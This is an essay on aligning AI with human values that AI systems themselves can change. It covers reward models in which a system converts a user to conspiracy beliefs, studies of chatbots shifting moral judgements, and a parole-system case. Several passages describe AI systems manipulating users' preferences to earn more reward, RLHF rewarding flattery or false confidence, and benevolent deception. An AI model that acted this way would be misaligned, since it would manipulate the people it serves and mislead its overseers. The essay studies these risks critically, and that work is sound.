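Reinforcement learning trains a system to collect as much reward as possible, and a reward function specifies how much reward each action earns. Developers usually treat this function as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind a person might be in. The situation s, the person's state of mind θ and the action a together determine the probabilities of the next situation s′ and the next state of mind θ′, so an action can change how the person will judge the next one. The reward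 is R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same action can earn different amounts depending on θ.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories at first, so showing them to him earns −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each later showing at +100. The original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, while the converted Bob would want it always to show them. No policy is best by both standards, so the developers have to decide which standard to use.

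They might judge each action by Bob's values at the time. If the system converts him, its running total is −100, 0, +100 and rising, so converting him produces a net gain from the third step onwards. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time work roughly like this, since each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment.

Judging everything by Bob's final values is worse, because his original objection no longer counts. The system then scores higher by changing his values to favor its action, even if it acts only once. RLHF comes close to this when raters judge an answer after reading it, because flattery or false confidence that persuades a rater can be rewarded as highly as a good answer.

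Following Bob's initial values could preserve bad ones, even though it may seem safer because the system apparently gains nothing by changing them. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers recorded his values, the system would keep him one, and would try to convert him again if he recovered. Following initial values can even require the system to cause a change that the person comes to regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then rate every further step at −10.

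Developers often make this choice without noticing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) explains that systems trained to imitate people favour the early preferences shown in demonstrations, RLHF favours later judgements, and recommender systems favour immediate ones. In the housing example, these would correspond to the survey before the trial, the one at the end and those along the way.

A system gains by changing people when the extra reward afterwards exceeds the reward lost in changing them. Suppose a system gives up 10 points of reward to shift a user's tastes, then earns 2 extra points a week. It is 2 points behind after four weeks but 2 points ahead after six. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a simple case in which a person has two possible states of mind and can't switch back. If the system can earn a higher average reward in the long run after the switch than it ever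 could without it, changing the person is the best policy over a long enough period.

Shorter planning periods don't reliably prevent this. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait because it gets a click now, even if it loses the user's trust later. A system that plans further ahead may avoid it. The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds that each either rewards objectionable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy.

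The same mathematics can describe good influence or bad. If Bob were a boy who hated reading until a teacher got him started, the numbers could be identical, and most people would approve of the influence.

### Evidence that systems change people

An induced preference shift is a change in people's preferences caused by the system that is meant to serve them. To measure one, researchers have to estimate what those preferences would have been without the system.

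Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender system on simulated users whose preferences it could change. The system scored 7.49 when judged by the preferences it had produced, but −0.08 when judged by the users' initial preferences. Penalising it for shifting preferences lowered the first score to 5.28 and raised the second to 6.21. These results show what can happen with real people only if their preferences change in the way the simulated users' did.

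*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments and observational studies of real recommender systems, some of which found that recommendations entrenched people's views, while others found the opposite. It notes that systematic reviews have reached no definite conclusion.

Chatbots can shift people's priorities even when they recommend nothing. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people who faced real dilemmas. Some participants first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to promote any values or settle the question. The others read a fixed set of AI-written considerations. Those who talked with a chatbot then gave more weight to personal interests, relative to social ones, than those who only read. The effect was small to moderate (0.37 to 0.51 standard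 deviations) and had almost vanished by the next task. A developer who measured people's values straight after a conversation would have recorded the chatbot's temporary effect as their settled view.

A chatbot designed to persuade may have a longer-lasting effect. In Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale and then discussed them with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for leniency if a person had rated an act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later they were 6.8. Ratings of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot did not change significantly.

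Because the chatbot always argued towards the middle, its effect is hard to separate from the tendency of extreme ratings to move towards the middle when people answer again. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this tendency as the explanation, but a larger study with the chatbot's side assigned at random would be more convincing.

Some influence of this kind is welcome. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is the reverse of what happened to Bob, and a system that held people to their initial values would have to avoid causing such changes.

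None of these experiments measured whether people became more willing to let machines make decisions. A chatbot that can change how people judge a manager who promotes a relative might also change their views on automated parole decisions, but this is a guess.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Changes in individual users' beliefs could feed back into the data used to train models for everyone. According to the lock-in hypothesis, models learn beliefs from people, strengthen those beliefs by repeating them with apparent authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs. Qiu and colleagues propose that this loop could lead a population to settle on a false belief and become too confident to give it up.

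In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person gathers her own evidence and also consults the AI, which pools everyone's opinions. She takes its answer as independent confirmation, although it partly reflects what she told it earlier, so she counts her own evidence twice. The AI then learns from her inflated confidence and passes it on to everyone else.

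Whether this causes a lasting error depends on how much the AI and the people trust each other. Let λ₁ be the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI, where 1 means treating the other's opinion as just as reliable as one's own. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1 or less, where N − 1 is the number of people, everyone's estimate eventually reaches the truth. If it is more than 1, their estimates never do. With 100 people and trust of 0.05 on both sides, the product is 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25, and the group gets the right answer. With trust of 0.2, it is 4, and the group stays wrong.

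That threshold is low, but the people in the model never talk to one another or check facts, and the AI's only information is what they tell it. The theorem also requires a true answer that people can measure. There is no agreed way to measure whether it is acceptable for a machine to decide on parole, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to moral views like this. People could still become more uniform and overconfident in those views.

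Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which a language model played 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority on one of four controversial topics. On every topic, the group converged on a view near one extreme. Real people may be harder to sway than a language model instructed to trust the authority.

The researchers analysed WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with older GPT models over a year. If the hypothesis is right, the ideas in users' messages should become less varied, especially after a version trained on newer human data replaces an old one. On morality, politics and religion, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. But on the researchers' main measure, the trend turned downwards after all three version changes. When they followed the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a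 loss of variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not.

Someone who writes about fewer ideas may not have changed her mind about any of them, and people may use a new version of a model for different things. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and suggest that AI companies could run randomised tests. Americans' opinions on AI are not obviously converging either, since Democrats' and Republicans' confidence that AI will act in the public interest moved in opposite directions as use grew. But party politics could be hiding a weaker tendency to converge.

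Personal assistants could cause another form of lock-in by holding users to their past values. Tomašev and colleagues model people whose values have to keep up with a changing society, while each person's assistant draws her back towards its record of her past values. With a single user and a steady rate of social change, the user's values lag by (α + λ)/(λw) steps, where α is the assistant's influence, λ is how quickly it updates its record, and w is how quickly she learns from experience. With the model's default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 if the assistant had no influence. Updating the record five times as fast would cut the lag to 24 steps. The user may never notice the lag, because the assistant's views stay close to her own and she continues to trust it.

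These results depend on the assumption that some set of values suits society best at any given time and that experience draws people towards it. If people were instead getting used to something they had good reason to reject, such as 30-second reviews of bail decisions, an assistant that held them to their earlier standards would slow the decline.

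## Which moral judgements an AI system should follow

Whether people's standards have improved or declined is a moral question that no survey can answer. Van de Poel largely separates describing value change from judging whether it is justified. A developer could therefore know exactly how and why people became more accepting of a machine decision, and still have to decide whether the machine should follow the new standard.

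The reason people became more accepting matters when deciding which judgements a system should follow. If residents have learned that an automated housing list makes fewer mistakes than they feared, a system that follows their new judgement benefits from what they learned. If they have merely got used to the list, they have no more reason to approve of it than before. If they have given up objecting, they still think the list is wrong, and a developer who takes their silence for consent will conclude the opposite of what they believe. Philosophers have proposed tests for whether a changed judgement should be taken at face value.

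### Sour grapes

Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) explains adaptive preferences with the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't have them, and he doesn't notice why. Adaptive preferences are a problem for the view that it is right to give people what they want. If people's wants adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so their satisfaction would be no guide to which policy to choose. Value learning has the same problem. If residents came to approve of whichever level of delegation their city used, a developer could not learn from their approval which level to build.

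Some adjustments to circumstances are harmless. A woman who can't afford to travel might deliberately cultivate an interest in gardening. Elster calls this character planning and doesn't object to it, but *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) argues that Elster never clearly separates it from what the fox does when he decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The fox's change of mind is unconscious, but so is becoming hungry or sleepy, and nobody thinks hunger threatens a person's autonomy. Asking whether people endorse their own preferences doesn't help either. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman described a wife brought up to be obedient, who dislikes washing the dishes and wishes she didn't mind it. Her dislike seems more her own than her wish does.

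Colburn's solution is that adaptive preferences depend on covert influence, an explanation that works only if the person is unaware of it. The fox could hardly keep thinking the grapes were sour if he knew he thought so only because they were out of reach, whereas the gardener can know exactly why she took up gardening and still enjoy it. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* is more lenient and argues that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing.

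Sour grapes can't explain the approval of organ transplantation, because people had gained a treatment rather than lost one. Surveillance is a more likely case. A commuter who passes a police camera at the only station in town might decide that being anonymous in the street was never worth much. But most Britons who accepted police facial recognition had not seen or heard of it in their own area, and they accepted it far more readily where crime was high, so they were probably weighing crime against privacy. The people who rated courts with a very brief human review as fair had only just read about them, so they had nothing to adapt to. Defendants who had never known a longer review might have adapted to a brief one.

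### Would the opposite change be better?

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, look for a different fault, which is preferring an arrangement merely because it is the current one. They cite a study of California electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered everyone the same six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with a reliable supply, 60% chose to keep it and 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable one. Of those with an unreliable supply, 58% chose to keep it and 6% chose the more reliable one.

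In the reversal test, someone who thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would have bad results considers changing it in the opposite direction. If she thinks that would be bad too, she has to explain why the present amount is better than anything near it. For example, if magistrates spend 20 minutes reviewing each bail recommendation from a computer, a resident who objects to both 15 minutes and 25 should explain why 20 is better. If reviews later shrink to 30 seconds, a resident who objects to both 15 seconds and five minutes should explain why 30 seconds is better. The test can therefore expose a bias against a new system or in favour of a familiar one.

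She may have a good explanation. Bostrom and Ord accept that a change can be too risky, or that its cost can outweigh its benefit, as it might if the United States went metric. To account for such replies, they propose a double reversal. In their example, a poison in the water supply threatens to make everyone less intelligent, and people take a permanent gene therapy that makes up for the damage. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so intelligence will rise. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this, which suggests that the therapy would have been a good idea even without the poison.

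Similarly, suppose that retirements leave a parole board short of experienced members, and the state gives the remaining members a risk score that makes up for the lost accuracy. Once new members gain experience, the board becomes more accurate than it ever was. If residents would not withdraw the score then, they have some reason to think that the state should have introduced it even without the retirements.

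By then, however, they have lived with the score for years, and may be reluctant to withdraw it because they are used to it. Bostrom and Ord consider whether people in their example would have got used to the therapy, and think this is unlikely to make much difference to the consequences. With machine decisions, getting used to them could greatly change the judgement that the test relies on.

The test also works only for quantities that can go up or down, such as the number of police camera vans or the 24 hours that the Harvard committee left between tests for brain death. It can't be applied to whether a person with a beating heart is dead. And it covers only consequences, whereas a prisoner who claims a right to a human judge doesn't have to show that the present amount of human judgement produces the best results.

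### Knowing where a belief came from

The philosopher Bernard Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, held that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power being justified has itself produced that acceptance. If a state drills its subjects into believing that its rule is just, their agreement is no evidence that it is. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, quotes an earlier book in which Williams argued that once a person learns that somebody's power is the sole reason she accepts a moral claim, she has no reason to go on accepting it. Children are also made to learn their multiplication tables, but realising this gives them no reason to give up the tables, because they can check the answers.

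Williams admitted that it is hard to decide what coercive power has "produced". Aytac objects that the principle excludes too much, because some people accept a state's power over others as part of their own identity. A voter who has never been arrested might support strict parole rules because they make her feel part of respectable society. Her support would not count under the principle, because the state's power explains it, although nobody has coerced her.

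Most people who approve of transplantation would probably still approve after learning that doctors redefined death partly to obtain organs, since most Americans in the 2015 survey didn't insist that an irreversibly comatose donor be dead before donating. They might be less likely to keep believing that brain-dead donors are already dead. With surveillance, the result would vary from person to person. Someone who supports police cameras because they have led to arrests still has a reason to support them, but someone who finds that she supports them only because the police installed them anyway no longer does.

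Courts where a magistrate reviews the software's output in name only do worst, because the state wants people to accept its decisions and also supplies the magistrate's signature that reassures them. Residents who learned that the magistrate almost never overrules the software could reasonably feel that the court had misled them.

### Seven proposals for one parole system

All three tests can cast doubt on a judgement, but a developer still needs a standard to put in its place. Suppose that a parole board has used an AI system for ten years. At first its members spent 20 minutes on each file before accepting or rejecting the system's advice, and now they spend 30 seconds. Before the system arrived, 35% of residents would have accepted 30-second approvals, and now 60% do. Nearly everyone has always accepted the advice when members read the file properly. If majority support counts as permission,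 seven proposals from the debate about AI and human values give these answers:

| What the system follows | Are 30-second approvals allowed? |
|---|---|
| Current judgements, regularly updated | Yes, while most residents accept them |
| Judgements from before deployment | No |
| Judgements people would make if better informed | Only if most would still accept them knowing how they work |
| The conclusions of a citizens' panel | Only if the panel agrees to them |
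| The direction of past moral change | Yes, and earlier than under current judgements |
| Norms agreed for the system's role | No, if the role is to advise people who really decide |
| Any of these, with a penalty for shifting preferences | The penalty doesn't settle it, but the system gains nothing by winning people over |

Today's residents have a strong claim to be heard, since they know the system better than anyone could have in advance and have to live with the results. Following their judgements would require developers to change their usual practice. Tomašev and colleagues point out that common training methods fix people's preferences when the data is collected and don't update them while the system is in use. But if residents have come to accept something because they adapted to the system, regular updates would count that acceptance as permission.

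Judgements made before deployment are free of its influence, but people made them about something they had never seen, and perhaps out of prejudice. A developer could reduce this problem by recording the conditions under which people would accept a system, as well as their verdicts. Many American women set such a condition in 1978, when they wanted IVF to wait for safety tests. Likewise, a resident who said ten years ago that she would accept quick approvals only if they still caught mistakes has described the evidence that would satisfy her. Recording conditions doesn't help when people later adopt a better principle than the one they started with.

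### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome* (2025) quotes his definition, which is roughly what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people they would like to be. *Positive Alignment* (2026) summarises the reasoning that it would be a mistake to build an AI that simply carries out people's present wishes, because those wishes may be confused, biased or self-destructive. The proposal could separate learning from habituation, since a change of mind that came only from familiarity should disappear when people know more and think longer.

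A modest version is practical. Pollsters could tell residents how long the board spends on each case and how often it rejects the advice, and count only the informed answers. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept that this works when people lack information, but argue that it fails when values change, because the new preferences may be no better informed than the old. More facts may never resolve a disagreement between a resident who believes that a prisoner is owed a person's attention and an equally well-informed neighbour who believes that the prisoner is owed only an accurate decision.

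Several recent papers therefore doubt that there is a single answer to extrapolate to. *Positive Alignment* does not assume that human flourishing has one coherent endpoint. The 2025 paper objects to treating moral disagreement as a mistake about some undiscovered deep truth, and *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) doesn't find extrapolated volition very useful. Defenders of extrapolated volition can reply that an AI unsure of what humanity would want has a reason to be cautious. The 2025 paper acknowledges that sophisticated versions use uncertainty in this way, but points out that they still give the unknown ideal the final authority.

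*Position* (2026) raises a different concern, that a system might deceive people for kind reasons after concluding that wiser people would approve. The paper proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness, on the grounds that people need these to achieve almost any goal, and leaves everything beyond it to people's differing values. This standard would prohibit a parole system from passing off 30-second approvals as careful review, but it would not rule out a machine that openly decided parole alone, if the law allowed it.

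### Asking citizens

A state could also ask real people to reason together. It might invite a hundred residents to hear from prisoners, victims, board members and auditors over several weekends, and then to agree on rules for the system. Unlike survey respondents, they would have to answer one another's reasons. The state could then point to an actual decision instead of a guess about what idealised people would want, which nobody can check. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think such deliberation is more feasible if people settle general standards instead of every detail of how developers build and train a system.

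The outcome would depend heavily on who took part in the discussion. *Constructive Alignment* cites formal models in which no single objective can satisfy everyone with a stake in a system, so somebody has to choose the members and the voting rule before the discussion starts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it can be right to give more weight to the people a system could harm most, partly because they tend to know more about the harm. In parole decisions, that argument favours prisoners, but the future victims of a prisoner released by mistake could make the same claim, and nobody knows who they are.

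Deliberation doesn't remove the influence of AI either. If the panel used a chatbot to summarise the evidence, the conversation might shift members' priorities, as it did when Americans discussed dilemmas with chatbots instructed to stay neutral. The panel's conclusions would also become outdated, and the state would have to decide when to convene another panel.

### Extrapolating moral progress

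An AI trained on respectable opinion in 1700 would probably have defended slavery, and today's majority may have moral blind spots of its own. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) want AI systems to learn how moral views have improved so that they don't entrench present views. They trained language models on historical texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st to represent each period's people, and used thousands of questions to measure each model on 19 dimensions of value. They then tested whether training methods could follow values as they changed, predict later values, and avoid holding back simulated people's moral progress when AI and people influenced each other.

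Some of the methods extend past trends into the future. In the parole example, continuing the rise from 35% to 60% over ten years in a straight line gives 85% after another ten. A system that followed the forecast would have allowed 30-second approvals before most residents accepted them. But the line would look the same whether residents had learned that the approvals were reliable or had stopped thinking about them.

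Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as neutral about the direction of moral progress. But on the prediction task, methods score higher the more closely they match the values of later centuries, so a lasting decline would count as progress. A defender could reply that a model might learn from the many reversals over nine centuries to tell reforms from fads, but someone would still have to say which changes were reforms.

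The early results don't clearly favour prediction. When the researchers trained models with RLHF, the best extrapolating method scored 29.5 on the prediction task, against 23.3 for the best method that followed current values. With another training method, following current values scored slightly higher, at 31.7 to 31.3. The researchers call the results exploratory and acknowledge that the models reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent. Almost all the texts were in English.

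### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers design AI systems to follow standards that suit each system's role and that the people it affects have negotiated, rather than to satisfy preferences. The researchers treat preferences as evidence of underlying values and norms. Driverless cars, for instance, should obey the rules of the road whatever their passengers would like. Much existing training already works this way, since people who compare chatbot answers usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, not which they would personally enjoy.

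The standards for advising a parole board might require a system to give reasons, report its uncertainty, and withhold further recommendations if members approve them faster than they can read them. These standards would still apply if a majority had grown comfortable with 30-second approvals, just as a speed limit stays in force when most drivers exceed it.

Voters, victims and prisoners might never agree on such standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreeing on norms should be easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome. They add that disagreement matters less where each group can run its own system with little harm to others. But a state cannot run a separate parole system for each group. They also suggest following norms that people would hypothetically agree to. Like extrapolated volition, this has the problem of replacing an actual agreement with somebody's estimate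 of one.

Roles can change as well. The same paper recommends that AI systems adapt as a society's norms evolve, which is sensible when people have reconsidered a rule and decided it was wrong. But if people came to count a click as a review, the board could keep its rule that a person must review each case while dropping the practice the rule was meant to protect.

### Penalising influence

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* proposes a method that discourages a system from changing people's preferences. Developers have to choose a baseline of "safe" change. Because people's tastes also change on their own, the paper suggests using an estimate of how a user's preferences would develop under random recommendations, rather than her initial preferences. The penalty depends on how much more she values what she chose than she would have with those estimated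 preferences. If she rates a video at 9 after months of the system's recommendations, and would have rated it at 4 after random ones, the difference is 5.

The method's main attraction is that developers don't need to know which changes are good. But according to the paper, any list of safe changes is likely to be incomplete, so the method will also penalise harmless systems. A parole system that won residents' support by publishing honest figures could be penalised as heavily as one that won it by misleading them.

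Parole has no obvious equivalent of random recommendations. The nearest substitute would be opinion in similar states without the system. If acceptance of quick approvals had risen from 35% to 45% there, the developer might attribute 10 points of the 25-point rise in states with the system to general change and discount the other 15. That would leave acceptance at 45%, short of a majority. The calculation assumes that opinion in both groups of states would have changed by the same amount without the system.

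### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Some of the disagreement about 30-second approvals is about facts. Auditors could plant errors in a sample of files and count how many the board caught. If members caught as many in 30 seconds as in 20 minutes, well-informed residents would have more reason to accept quick approvals, and those who had objected only to missed errors would no longer have a reason to object. If members caught almost none, and residents heard about it, fewer residents would probably accept quick approvals. Today's judgements and the old ones might then support the same rule.

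An audit could not show whether a prisoner is owed a person's attention when a machine decides just as accurately, whether his view should count for more than a voter's, or whether a community may lower a standard simply because it no longer cares about it. Someone who thinks a community may do that could follow current judgements even after learning that habituation had produced them. Someone who thinks the prisoner has a right to the hearing would refuse to follow them, even if 90% of people accepted quick approvals.
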